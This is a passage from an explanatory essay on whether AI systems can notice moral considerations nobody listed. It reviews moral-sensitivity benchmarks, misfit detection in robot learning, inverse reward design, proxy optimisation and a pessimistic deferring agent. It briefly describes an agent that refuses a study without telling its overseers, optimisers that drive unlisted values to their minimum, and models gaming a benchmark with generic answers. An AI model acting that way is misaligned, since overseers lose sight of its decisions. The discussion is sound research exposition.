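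The fifth task is close to what a referral scheme needs, because a system that asks for more information doesn't treat the case as settled. Four models did better than the public at this task on the published stories, and Gemini still did better on the new ones, although it was worse at finding relevant features. A system like that might ask where the donors live without identifying why the answer matters, and the question could prompt a committee member to think of the valley.

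### Irrelevant details that change the answer

A model can also make the opposite mistake and give weight to something that does not matter. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) placed unrelated texts and pictures before moral questions. They collected 30 short texts and 30 pictures, a third of them pleasant, a third neutral and a third unpleasant. One text might describe a picnic and another a foul smell.

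One set of questions offered a choice between two actions, only one of which followed a common moral rule. In the easy cases the right choice was obvious, as when the options were to help the victim of a hit-and-run or ignore them. Adding unpleasant texts lowered the probability that Llama 3.2, a small model, would choose the right action by more than 30% on average, even in easy cases. Pleasant and neutral texts lowered it too, so much of the effect came from adding any text. Compared with neutral texts, unpleasant ones lowered the probability by at most a little over 10% in any model.

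Three of the four models had only 3 or 4 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. The fourth, GPT-4.1, shifted its judgements in the easy cases but showed no significant change when it judged other people's behaviour in everyday situations or in disputes from Reddit. Letting a model reason before it answered reduced the effect but did not remove it. Telling models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably reduce the effect, and it made the effect larger in two of them.

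An AI that refers cases when its confidence is low could therefore refer one application and approve an otherwise identical one because of an unrelated sentence at the top. That is a good reason to fix distractibility, but fixing it would do little about omissions. The hospital's original system would completely ignore a description of a picnic because none of its three features covers picnics, and it ignores the valley for the same reason.

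### What models find when the prompt asks for more

A simpler test of sensitivity is to ask models which moral concerns a text expresses. *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (Skórski and Landowska, 2025) used about 35,000 tweets and 18,000 Reddit comments that people had labelled using Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For example, a post calling marriage sacred would fall under sanctity.

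With a simple prompt, the models missed many of these concerns, especially loyalty and sanctity. Claude Sonnet 4 missed 54% of the Reddit comments labelled for loyalty and 70% of those labelled for sanctity, and GPT-4o-mini missed about 90% of each. Skórski and Landowska then wrote a longer prompt stating that a text can express several concerns at once. The table shows its effect on Claude Sonnet 3.7's labelling of the Reddit comments. A false alarm is a comment that the model labelled with a concern when no human annotator did.

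| Concern | Missed, simple prompt | Missed, longer prompt | False alarms, simple prompt | False alarms, longer prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 36% | 21% | 16% | 29% |
| Fairness | 39% | 22% | 26% | 43% |
| Loyalty | 58% | 26% | 9% | 35% |
| Authority | 52% | 25% | 14% | 38% |
| Sanctity | 70% | 43% | 7% | 20% |
| Any moral concern | 18% | 2% | 37% | 79% |

The model found many more examples of sanctity when the prompt encouraged it to, so it had the concept but applied it sparingly. Similarly, the hospital's system stored the donors' district but did not use it. At least for this model, the table supports a milder conclusion than Skórski and Landowska's, which is that language models have fundamental limitations in moral reasoning.

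The labelling method also made the models look worse. A comment counted as expressing a concern if even one annotator thought so, so a model that agreed with the majority of annotators would still miss some labels.

Small models trained for this task did better than the language models, but mainly when their training comments came from the same collection as the test comments. Skórski and Landowska report F1, a measure that combines the share of true cases a model finds with the share of its findings that are correct. In detecting loyalty in Reddit comments, a small model trained on other Reddit comments scored 0.54, one trained on tweets scored 0.39, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.40. Moral omissions usually arise in cases unlike the training data, where the advantage of special training seems to be much smaller.

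The last row of the table is discouraging for a referral scheme. If a hospital told its model to look harder for moral concerns and refer whatever it found, and the model behaved as it did on Reddit, it would also refer four out of five cases in which no annotator saw any moral concern, so the committee would have to read nearly every case.

### Stable answers and complete answers

*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, 2026), a more recent study from the same group as *Discerning What Matters*, is more favourable to the models. It introduces MORPH-1K, a test of 1,000 cases. Eight models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, listed the morally relevant features of each case, then did so again after the researchers had added an unrelated emotional story, irrelevant details, or an old chat about something else. A model that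 is sensitive to the right features should give much the same list both times.

To compare two lists, the researchers used a separate model that turns text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures the similarity, with 1 as the highest value. Let *F* be the list for the clean case, with *n* features, and *G* the list for the noisy case. Each feature in *F* is matched with the most similar feature in *G*, and the score is the average:

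*S*(*F* → *G*) = (1/*n*) ∑ max cos(*f*, *g*),

where the sum runs over the features *f* in *F*, and the maximum is over the features *g* in *G*. The researchers also computed the score from *G* to *F*.

The models' average scores ranged from 0.80 to 0.86. Answers to unrelated cases set a floor of between 0.57 and 0.69, depending on the model. As a check, the researchers tested a model with only half a billion parameters, and its scores fell to the floor or below it under several kinds of noise. Noise often changed how many features the eight main models listed, but the meaning of the lists seemed to stay much the same.

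This doesn't contradict the 2025 results, because the earlier study compared models with people and the later one compared each model with itself. The newer models may well be better at finding relevant features too. But the researchers did not run the six older models on MORPH-1K, so the scores can't separate the effect of better models from the effect of a different test.

A stable list can also be incomplete. Suppose a model reads a version of the valley study and lists consent, privacy and medical benefit. It then reads the same version with an added paragraph about the hospital's car park and lists the same three. Both scores are 1. Neither list includes the effect on the neighbours, but leaving it out does not lower either score.

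The score would also barely change if noise caused a model to leave out a feature. Suppose the clean list has eight features, and seven have a close match in the noisy list, with a similarity of 0.88. The eighth is missing from the noisy list, and its nearest match has a similarity of only 0.60. The average falls only from 0.88 to about 0.85, still far above the floor. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that the changes in the number of features could reflect moral differences too fine for their measure to detect.

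They also point out that a model could get a perfect score by giving the same generic answer every time. The floor partly protects against this, because such a model would also give that answer to unrelated cases, raising its floor to 1. There is no similar protection against a consideration that a model always leaves out.

The test would even penalise a model for noticing a moral consideration that the experts had missed. GPT-5.4 added the irrelevant details, and two experts who checked a sample of 30 cases agreed almost completely that they were irrelevant. Suppose one of the details was that all the donors came from the same valley, and the experts, who had never thought about harm to communities, accepted it as irrelevant. A model that listed the effect on the valley in the noisy case would be listing a feature with no match in the clean case, so it would score lower than a model that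 ignored the valley.

The cases are unlikely to include overlooked considerations because of how the researchers built them. Claude Opus 4.6 produced themes for the five moral foundations from a dictionary of more than 3,000 words with moral scores, and GPT-5.4 wrote stories around those themes. The researchers then used the dictionary to remove stories with too little moral vocabulary, and gave priority to the clearest examples. This filter would probably have removed a story about a wrong that nobody had yet named.

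### Lists that designers write in advance

The same limit applies to other tests of moral sensitivity. *Position* (Kierans, Dutt and colleagues, 2026), a critical review of the field, points out that no general method exists for deciding which features of a situation are morally relevant. Evaluations can therefore cover only the features their designers anticipated.

Kierans and colleagues separate two tasks that researchers often confuse. One is predicting the judgements a particular population would make about a question. The other is reaching a judgement by correctly applying a moral theory's principles to the question's morally relevant features. A model could do very well at either and still miss the valley. A model that predicted the hospital committee's judgements perfectly would predict approval, because the committee had overlooked communities too. Even if a model applied a theory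 perfectly, it would still need to be told which features were relevant.

MoReBench, a 2025 benchmark, can expose some omissions that a stability score can't. Experts write a list of criteria for each scenario in advance, and a model earns credit for each criterion its reasoning meets. If "considers people who did not give blood" is on the list and the model doesn't mention them, it loses credit however consistent its answers are.

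But the experts can only list what they have thought of, so a model would earn nothing for raising a valid consideration they missed. It might even lose points, because MoReBench adjusts its scores for length so that models cannot score higher just by writing more. This would seem to discourage models from discussing anything the experts had not anticipated. Kierans and colleagues object that the adjustment rewards minimal answers that meet the criteria but reveal little of the reasoning.

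They add that a model can mention a consideration without using it. It could list the neighbours among twelve possible concerns and then approve the study without explaining why their interests did not count. If the hospital kept only the decision, the committee would not learn that the model had mentioned the neighbours.

### How to test for an omission

To test whether a model can notice a consideration nobody has taught it, researchers need one that they know about and the model doesn't. All the evaluations above use considerations that were familiar long before the models existed.

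One test is to withhold the consideration from training. A model trained only on text from before 1970 could read Carmita Wood's account of her job and decide whether to pay her claim, refuse it, or refer it to a person. Researchers could also train a model on modern text with every discussion of harm to groups removed. But old texts may describe the problem in other words, as the early lawsuits did when they drew on racial discrimination. Thorough filtering of modern text might also remove facts the model needs, such as what a genetic finding implies about a donor's relatives. The model could then fail because it lacked those facts, which would reveal little about its moral sensitivity.

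Another approach uses considerations that people recognised only after a model's training data ended. Researchers could collect new complaints, court rulings and ethics committee decisions, and check whether the model would have raised the same issue from the original case file. Institutions actually missed these issues, which makes them better test material than invented ones. But they stop working as a test once developers train a new model on them, and an issue that is new to a court may have been discussed elsewhere for years.

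Either test would have to avoid asking the model to look for moral issues. Kilov and colleagues asked for a list of morally relevant features in both of their studies, and Skórski and Landowska's results suggest that a prompt can greatly change what a model reports. The test should use the kind of instruction that a system processing applications usually has, such as "Decide whether this application meets our rules."

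The test should also measure the difference in referral rates between cases with the consideration and matched cases without it. Suppose researchers write 200 pairs of applications that differ only in whether a finding would affect a community. If a model refers 150 applications from each group, its high referral rate reflects general caution. If it instead refers 30 of the applications that affect a community and 10 of the others, the consideration has some influence on its referrals, though it still misses 170 cases.

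If a model noticed one withheld consideration, that would not show that it would notice others. A model may easily work out harm to communities from ordinary ideas about privacy, but other considerations may be harder to infer. Researchers would need to withhold many considerations, one at a time, to learn which kinds a model tends to find.

### Deriving a consideration from the ones already known

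A model might be able to work out a missing consideration by reasoning from what it already knows. Language models learn from incomplete and partly false data, but Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, suggested in a 2024 interview that "all the true things are connected in the world", so a model could use those connections to fill gaps and correct errors.

The philosopher Matthieu Queloz, in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* (2025), argues that this may fail for truths about values. He calls a set of truths systematic if it is consistent, meaning that it contains no contradictions, and cohesive, meaning that its members support one another so that some can be inferred from others. He illustrates cohesion with a grid of three rows and three columns that contains a single *x*, in the middle row of the first column. Suppose that the statement "the *x* is not in the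 third column" goes missing. Someone can recover it from four others:

1. There is exactly one *x*.
2. It is not in the first row.
3. It is not in the third row.
4. It is not in the middle square of the third column.

Statements 1 to 3 put the *x* in the middle row, and statement 4 rules out that row's square in the third column.

Queloz doubts that truths about values fit together in this way. He draws on value pluralism, the view that there are many distinct values, that they often conflict, and that people have no common scale for weighing them. When honesty conflicts with kindness, both can remain genuine reasons, and whoever chooses between them may rightly regret the loss. So a conflict between values, unlike one between beliefs about geography, doesn't mean that one side is an error a model could correct. If truths about values don't imply one another either, a model can't infer a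 missing one from the others. Queloz concludes that a model's picture of values can be only as complete as its data.

The hospital's three considerations seem to support his view. Even if donors should consent, researchers should protect donors' identities, and research should bring benefits, it doesn't follow that a finding can wrong people who never gave blood, or that it can't.

But this argument does more to show that values conflict than that they are unconnected. Liberty and equality can conflict, and a person who cares about both can still reason from either one to new cases. A model also has more than three principles to work with. It has almost certainly learned that harming people without their agreement is usually wrong, and it can infer from facts about genetics that a finding about the donors also describes their relatives. Together these give it a reason to worry about the valley.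 The step it missed was working out who would be affected. That is a question of fact, and Queloz accepts that inference can fill gaps of that kind.

History partly supports this reply. The early harassment plaintiffs and the Havasupai each extended an idea that the law already recognised. A judge could accept the old idea and reject the new one, and several did, so neither step was a strict deduction. But both produced a consideration that other people could then examine.

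Queloz grants that language models are already much better than people at generating large numbers of possibly relevant considerations, and that they can draw attention to aspects nobody had thought of. His example is Kaleido, a model trained on 218,000 values, rights and duties that GPT-4 generated for 31,000 situations. Given a new situation, Kaleido generates 100 considerations, removes duplicates and the less relevant ones, and classifies each of the rest as counting for or against the action.

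The filtering step is the weak point. Queloz explains that Kaleido's relevance score comes close to predicting whether GPT-4 would have produced that consideration for that situation. An unusual consideration would therefore get a low score, even if it was the one that mattered. A looser filter would keep more unusual considerations but also more irrelevant ones, so the committee would again have too much to read.

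Queloz also argues that even a model that reliably picked out the relevant considerations could not decide how important each one is to the person who has to act. In *On the Fundamental Limitations of AI Moral Advisors* (2025), part of a later exchange with the philosopher Muriel Leuenberger, Queloz extends his doubts from advisors tailored to one person to general-purpose ones.

A referral scheme can work despite much of this, because referring a study requires less of a model than advising on it. To refer the valley study, the model only has to find a plausible reason for the committee to look, and an argument by analogy can supply one. It doesn't have to establish that harm to a community is wrong, or weigh that harm against a better treatment for alcoholism. If the committee rejects the analogy, it loses the time it took to read one more application.

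## Inferring a missing value from human behaviour the system cannot explain

A system with no concept of harm to a community can still observe what people do because of that harm. Suppose the hospital's committee refuses a study with clear consent, well-protected donors and a promising medical benefit. The system predicted an approval, and none of its three features explains the refusal. This misfit suggests that the system is missing something but doesn't show what. Unlike a check for disagreement among hypotheses, which helps to decide which one is right, a check for misfit tests whether any of them is.

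### What a single choice can reveal

To recognise misfit, the system needs a model of how reliably people act on their values. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) uses a standard robotics model in which people usually pick the better option but sometimes don't. The probability that a person chooses an option is proportional to *e*^(β*R*), where *R* is the option's value according to the system's features and β measures how closely people's choices follow those values. When β is 0, choices are random, and as β grows, people become almost certain to choose the best option. Roboticists usually fix β in advance, but Bobu and colleagues estimate it from behaviour and treat a low estimate as a sign that the robot's features do not explain what the person did.

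Suppose that by the system's features, approving a study is worth 2 and refusing it is worth 1. The committee refuses. The probability of this is

P(refuse) = *e*^β / (*e*^β + *e*^(2β)) = 1 / (1 + *e*^β).

If the features are sufficient and the committee normally follows them with a β of 5, the probability of a refusal is about 0.0067. If the features leave out the committee's real reason, its decision may look random to the system, so β is 0 and the probability is 0.5. The refusal is therefore about 75 times as likely if a feature is missing. If the system initially gave a missing feature a 5% probability, or odds of 1 to 19, this one refusal raises the odds to about 75 to 19, which is a probability of about 80%.

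The result depends heavily on how consistent people normally are. For a committee that often decides erratically, with a β of 2, the same refusal raises the probability to only about 18%. The scale of the values also matters, because multiplying every value by 5 and dividing β by 5 leaves all the probabilities unchanged. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), a longer version of the work, deals with this by fixing the overall size of the feature weights.

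A hospital's system would also need a separate estimate of β for each decision or narrow group of decisions, rather than one for all of them together. Each ordinary decision that goes as predicted is about twice as likely under a β of 5 as under a β of 0, so two of them bring the odds of 4 to 1 back to even. If harm to communities affects one request in 100, the 99 ordinary ones will hide the misfit in a combined estimate.

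### Pushing a robot arm

Bobu and colleagues tested the idea on a robot arm that carried a cup while people pushed it to correct its path. In their example, a woman pushes the arm away from her body, but the robot has no feature for distance from people. Her push also happens to bring the cup slightly closer to the table, and the robot does have a feature for distance from the table. An ordinary learning robot therefore infers that she wants the cup lower.

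The robot can detect the mistake from the effort she wasted. Let *u* be her push and *u*\* the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. The estimate is

β = *k* / (2(‖*u*‖² − ‖*u*\*‖²)),

where *k* is the number of dimensions of the push, for example 7 for an arm with seven joints. Suppose her push has a squared size of 10. If the smallest push that lowers the cup equally has a squared size of 9, she was pushing almost straight down, and β is 3.5. If a push with a squared size of 1 would have been enough, β is about 0.39, and she was probably trying to change something else.

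Twelve people pushed the arm to change the cup's height, its angle or its distance from them. The researchers then calculated β as though the robot's model included only some of these features. The estimates were close to zero when the model lacked the feature the person was correcting, and significantly higher when it included that feature (p = 0.0017).

In a user study, 12 people corrected two versions of the robot, one with a fixed β and one that estimated it. Estimating β brought the robot's final path significantly closer to the desired one when the robot lacked the relevant feature (p = 0.001), but made no significant difference when it had the feature. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the estimating version, but they did not find it significantly better at completing the task or at understanding what they wanted.

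This is to be expected, because the robot largely ignored pushes it could not explain. Ignoring them keeps it from learning something false. In the hospital, a similar response would keep the system from concluding, after an unexplained refusal, that the committee no longer trusted broad consent forms. But the system would go on approving studies like the one in the valley. Bobu and colleagues mention in the 2020 paper that a robot could instead stop and ask for clarification, and a referral scheme would need the system to do the same.

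### Mistakes in both directions

For the 2020 paper, the researchers also had 12 people guide the arm through whole movements. The robot had features for efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. The table shows what the robot inferred in four situations.

| What people tried to show | Did the robot have the feature? | What the robot inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | The right goal, with high confidence from 10 of the 12 demonstrations |
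| Keep the cup away from their bodies | No | Low confidence in every goal |
| The same, from a different starting position | No | From some demonstrations, high confidence that the person wanted to protect the laptop |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | No clear goal from a single demonstration, but the right one from all 12 together |

The third situation is the most worrying for moral omissions. Some of the paths that kept the cup away from the person also kept it away from the laptop, so the robot attributed the effect of the missing feature to a known one. It found no misfit because this false explanation fit the paths well. The hospital's records could produce the same error. If most of the community studies that the committee refuses have few donors, the system can attribute the refusals to concern that the donors are easy to identify, and it will then approve a study of a large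 valley.

Other demonstrations in the same situation passed close to the laptop while avoiding the person, and these did produce low confidence. More varied behaviour can therefore distinguish a missing feature from a known one that resembles it. But the more features a system has, the more likely some combination of them will explain any particular choice. Bobu and colleagues call this a fundamental problem and think that only much more data, from more varied situations, can solve it. A large language model is an extreme case. It can probably find a reason for almost any refusal in the wording of the consent form, so it may seldom encounter a refusal it cannot explain.

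In the last situation, the robot had the right feature, but people did not act on it as the model assumed. The optimal path lowers the cup at once and keeps it just above the table, but most people lowered it gradually. A sensible person can therefore seem to care about something the robot doesn't know about.

Careless people cause the same problem. Suppose that before the committee's refusal there was a 5% chance that it was deciding carelessly, a 5% chance that a feature was missing, and a 90% chance that neither was true. If carelessness also makes the chance of a refusal 50%, then after the refusal carelessness and a missing feature each have a probability of about 45%, and the system cannot tell from this evidence which is more likely.

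Observing repeated decisions can help, but estimating β alone is not enough. Suppose the committee reviews ten such studies. If it is careless, it will refuse about five, and if it has an unknown reason, it may refuse all ten. The best estimate of β is 0 in both cases, because β cannot be negative. But a careless committee would refuse all ten only about one time in 1,000, so a system that also looked at the pattern of refusals could tell the two cases apart.

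### Whose behaviour the system observes

The robot gets its evidence from a person who already knows what is wrong and acts on it. In the valley study, the system approves the application without showing it to the committee, so there is no human decision that it could fail to predict. The evidence has to come from other cases.

Some cases will reach the committee by accident, as about 5 in every 100 community requests do for unrelated reasons. If the members have a 20% chance of noticing the issue in each of those five, they have a 67% chance of noticing it at least once. If they have a 1% chance in each, as they might if they have never thought about communities, the chance of noticing it at least once is 5%. If they never notice it, they approve all five, as the system predicted, and the system becomes more confident in its features.

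It may be better to observe the people a decision affects rather than just the officials who make it. Carmita Wood left her job at Cornell after eight years for no reason that the benefits office recognised. Judged by the features the office considered, she chose an option worth much less than the job she had, so those features could not explain her resignation. The official's refusal of her claim for benefits, however, was easy to predict. A system that learned only from officials' decisions would therefore have found nothing to explain. If it had also modelled why people leave steady jobs, it might have detected that its model did not account for her resignation.

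### Asking people to teach the feature

Once a robot has found that it cannot explain a person's behaviour, it still has to learn what feature it lacks. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021), the robot asks about the missing feature alone, because complete demonstrations of the task would mix that feature with everything else the person cares about. When β falls below a threshold, the person provides "feature traces", in which she moves the robot's arm from a position where the feature is strong to one where it is weak. To teach distance from a laptop, she starts with the arm above the laptop and moves it away until she is comfortable with the distance.

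A neural network then learns to give each position on a trace a higher value than all the later ones. A small amount of teaching provides a lot of information, because each trace contains many pairs of positions to compare. In one set of experiments, traces had 39 positions on average, and a trace of that length contains 741 pairs. The robot then adds the new feature to its list and uses the correction it could not explain to work out how much the feature matters.

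The researchers withheld one feature at a time in three tasks. When an expert in the method gave the traces, the robot learned what the person wanted more accurately than a network that learned from full demonstrations. Twelve people new to the method then taught three features in simulation, with ten traces each. Their features were much closer in quality to an expert's than to random ones, and led to better results than full demonstrations an expert gave on the real robot.

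However, the researchers had told the participants which feature to teach. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested whether people can teach a feature they know only implicitly, and that people may not know how to demonstrate something as abstract as comfort. Several of the women in Ithaca would have had this difficulty before they compared their experiences.

The method could still be useful once someone on the committee can recognise the problem. A member could rank old applications by how much they harm a community, without having to define that harm. The ranking would provide the same sort of comparisons as a trace. But this works only if the application form records where the donors live, just as the robot's raw input included the laptop's position.

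### Searching for data that nobody collected

Exploratory machine learning addresses the case where the necessary information is missing from the records, as in the clinic without a CT scanner. The method of Zhang and colleagues has three components: a rejection model that sets aside uncertain cases, a feature acquisition step that tests candidate features, and a model cascade. In the cascade, the first model classifies the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a second model that has the new feature. People can then examine the cases that remain uncertain and decide whether they belong to an unknown class.

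To save money, the learner drops the worse half of the candidates after each round of measurements. With eight candidates and a budget of 2,400 measurements, an equal split would give each candidate 300. Three rounds of 800 instead give the successful candidate 100, then 200, then 400, so the final model has 700 measurements to learn from.

The researchers tested this on handwritten digits, for which they had six descriptions of varying quality. They gave the learner one description and kept the other five as candidates. Some digits belonged to a hidden class, and the training data labelled them as one of two known classes. The table shows the results for four starting descriptions with the largest budget.

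| Starting description | Accuracy without new features | Accuracy with the method | How often it chose one of the two best candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile correlations | 93.4% | 92.5% | 44% |
| Karhunen-Loève coefficients | 86.9% | 88.2% | 56% |
| Fourier coefficients | 68.7% | 89.4% | 92% |
| Morphological features | 57.5% | 87.0% | 90% |

The method did very well when the original features were poor. When they were good, it chose one of the two best candidates only about half the time, although the choice mattered less then. In another test, the learner had data from one of nine body sensors, and the labels described jogging as either walking or running. The method picked one of the two best additional sensors for eight of the nine starting sensors.

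Moral omissions are harder for this method to catch because the hospital's three features predict the committee's decisions almost perfectly. The tests also mislabelled the hidden class at random, which made the learner uncertain about it. If the records had labelled every jogger as running, the learner could have been confident about joggers and never looked for another sensor. A committee that has approved every community study has labelled those studies just as consistently, so a learner could be confident about them too.

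Zhang and colleagues assume that confident predictions are safe, and argue that the problem would be intractable otherwise. The learner would need an oracle that could give the right labels from features that are insufficient for the task.

### Letting a language model suggest what is missing

Exploratory machine learning needs a list of candidate features, and a language model could write one. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, describe a system called ALGAE that does this for robots:

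1. The robot computes the best path according to its current features.
2. GPT-4o receives this path, a path that a person demonstrated, and a description of the task. It names the feature that most probably explains the difference.
3. GPT-4o writes code to compute the feature.
4. The robot learns new weights and compares its path with the person's again. If they still differ too much, it returns to the first step.

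In simulations with new destinations, the learned rewards scored 1.00 when the missing feature was a stove or lava to avoid, 0.99 when it was water to reach, and 0.90 when it was a laptop to keep a coffee cup away from. A score of 1 means the best possible path and 0 the worst. A language model would think of these features easily, and the scores do not measure how well it would handle a consideration that few people have written about.

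The simulations also depended on information that a deployed system would lack. The researchers checked whether the paths still differed by measuring the distance between them using the true features, including the missing one. Peng and colleagues write that ideally a human user would judge whether the robot was doing the right thing. If the system lacked a moral consideration, that user would have to notice that it was missing.

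Even so, the approach seems promising for the hospital. After an unexplained refusal, the system could give a language model the refused application and an approved one with the same three values, and ask what might explain the different decisions. This question is much narrower than whether an application raises any moral concern, so it would probably produce fewer false alarms. The model might suggest the valley or the freezer. The system could check both against other refusals, then ask the committee whether it had refused for the suggested reason.

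*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a related way for a robot to choose questions without waiting for a person to make a surprising choice. When people demonstrate a task, they tend to keep the features they are optimising at similar values and let others vary. If a feature varies widely, the robot treats this as a sign that the demonstrations may not have specified it well enough. It then explains the gap in words and asks for demonstrations that address it. The robot recovered people's goals significantly better with these targeted questions than with random questions or passive data collection.

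The robot can measure how much a feature varies only if it can compute that feature, so the method best suits features that a system represents but does not use. If the hospital's system stores donors' home districts, it could ask the committee whether it matters that all the donors come from one place. A feature that nobody cares about also varies widely, so the system would probably ask about freezers too. The committee could dismiss the question about freezers in seconds, and the question about districts might make someone think of the valley for the first time.

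### Features that nobody had a reason to value

Inverse reward design works without anyone correcting the system. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who writes a reward function for a robot that will travel over grass and dirt. She does not mention lava because she does not expect the robot to encounter any. A robot that takes her function literally will drive through lava if that is the shortest route.

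Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the function as evidence about what Alice wants in the environment she wrote it for. They assume that designers tend to choose functions that lead to good behaviour there. If *w* is what she really wants, the probability that she writes a given function is proportional to *e*^(β*V*), where *V* is the value, according to *w*, of the behaviour the function produces in the training environment. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) lists what the robot must know to infer *w* from her choice: the function she wrote, the functions she could have written, and the behaviour each would produce.

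Suppose Alice either has no objection to lava or considers each square of it as bad as ten extra moves. The two possibilities lead to the same behaviour in a training environment without lava, so her function is equally likely under both. Its silence about lava leaves their relative probability where it was. Now the robot can reach its target in four moves, two of them onto lava, or take eight moves to go around:

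| Route | Value if lava is harmless | Value if lava is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Across the lava | −4 | −24 |
| Around it | −8 | −8 |

If the robot assigns a 10% chance to lava being harmful, the expected value of crossing is −6, which is better than the −8 for going around, so uncertainty alone isn't always enough to stop it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combine the inference with risk-averse planning. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes one version, which chooses the route with the best worst case and so goes around. A referral scheme could use the same uncertainty as a reason to ask a person.

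In the simplest experiments, the robot had a feature for lava that the designer's reward function did not penalise. In harder ones, it had no lava feature, only raw observations that differed for each type of terrain, and it still avoided the lava. In another example, some squares registered as grass on one sensor and as the target on another, although the two sensors had always agreed in training. The robot went to a target on which both agreed. Inverse reward design can thus detect when two things that used to occur together separate, as heartbeat and brain function did with the use of ventilators, as long as the system measures both.

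For the hospital, this method is most useful if the system stores home districts and all its earlier studies drew on many districts. Those studies could not have shown whether concentrating on one valley matters, so the system should not treat the committee's silence as approval. It would have a reason to refer the valley study even though nobody had ever objected to a similar one.

The result reverses if the committee has already approved several single-valley studies without thinking about the neighbours. Inverse reward design assumes that the designer's choices were nearly optimal for the cases in the training environment. The system would therefore take those approvals as evidence that the committee did not object to such studies, and more approvals made with the same omission would make it more certain.

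## Caution toward whatever has no precedent

A system that ignores one of a community's interests can do more damage if it searches for the best studies than if it only sorts incoming applications. Sorting does harm when a harmful study happens to arrive, but a search can lead towards such studies, because harm to the ignored interest doesn't count against a study. For example, isolated populations are often especially useful to geneticists, so a system that looked for studies with a high expected benefit would tend to favour ones like the valley study.

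### How optimisation uses up an unlisted value

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a world with many attributes and a person who is better off with more of any of them. A constraint limits how much of them the world can hold in total. The person gives a robot a proxy, an objective that mentions only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps increasing the proxy as far as the constraint allows.

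Their example is a content recommendation system. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, content diversity and community well-being, but their proxy includes only revenue and engagement. Utility is the sum of the four attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The table gives illustrative numbers for the case where no attribute can fall below zero.

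| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| Robot has used up the slack | 3.7 | 3.7 | 6 | 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| All four equal | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Highest possible proxy | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The omission does no harm at first, and optimising the proxy even helps. The harm comes later, when revenue can grow further only by reducing diversity and well-being.

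Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute the proxy omits ends at its minimum, because otherwise the robot could raise the proxy by giving up a little more of that attribute. They also show that if pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable, the person's utility ends up below any given level, provided some omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds whichever attributes the proxy mentions and whatever algorithm the robot uses.

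The result assumes that the attributes compete for the same resources. If protecting communities did not reduce medical benefit, a hospital system would gain nothing by sacrificing them. The result also assumes a robot that optimises without limit, which poorly describes a system that approves a few hundred applications a year.

One remedy in the paper is to update the proxy regularly. At each step the person lists the attributes that matter most, measured by how much utility each adds per unit of the shared resource. If the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for the person to react, utility keeps rising. But the person in this model knows what they value and lacks only the means to write it all down. A committee that had never thought about communities would leave them out of every update, so it needs a protection that doesn't depend on listing what matters.

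### An agent that plans for the worst case

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, design an agent that avoids causing events that have never happened before. It has a mentor, a human or a trusted policy that chooses the action whenever the agent defers. At each step the agent does the following:

1. It holds a large set of world-models, each of which predicts the observations and rewards that will follow any series of actions. Each model has a weight, which is its probability given everything observed so far.
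2. It takes the models in order of weight until together they cover more than a share β of its belief. This β is unrelated to the β that measures how closely people's choices follow their values.
3. For every plan, it finds the lowest expected reward that any of these models predicts. It prefers the plan whose worst case is best.
4. To decide whether to defer, it draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their weights, and computes the reward the mentor would get in that world. It defers if this exceeds its own worst-case reward by more than a random positive margin. It also defers if its own worst-case reward is zero, the lowest possible value.

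Suppose the hospital runs such an agent on records that include the donors' home districts, and no earlier study drew all its donors from one district. The agent's most probable model, with a weight of 0.90, treats the valley study like any other and predicts a long-run reward of 0.9 after approval and 0.6 after refusal. A model with a weight of 0.05 makes the same predictions, except that approving a single-district study brings zero reward forever. A model with a weight of 0.04 instead predicts zero reward forever after *refusing* such a study.

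| β | Models the agent considers | Worst case if it approves | Worst case if it refuses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | Ordinary model only | 0.9 | 0.6 | Approves |
| 0.93 | Also "approval is disastrous" | 0 | 0.6 | Usually refuses |
| 0.98 | Also "refusal is disastrous" | 0 | 0 | Defers to the committee |

At 0.93 the agent usually turns the study down without asking anyone. If it is sure the committee would approve, and the random margin is uniform between 0 and 2, it has about a 14% chance of deferring. At 0.98 either answer would be unprecedented, so the agent cannot safely choose either and has to ask. A moderately pessimistic agent would therefore protect the valley, but the committee would usually not learn that the question had come up.

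### The Probably Respecting Precedent theorem

Let *E* be an event that has not happened yet. Cohen and Hutter's main safety result is a lower bound on the probability that the agent never causes *E* for the first time. Either *E* never happens, or the mentor chooses the action that first brings it about. The bound is

1 − (1 − β) / (*c_E* *w*(μ)),

where μ is the true world, *w*(μ) is the weight the agent gives it at the start, and *c_E* is a positive constant that depends on the event. The proof has four steps:

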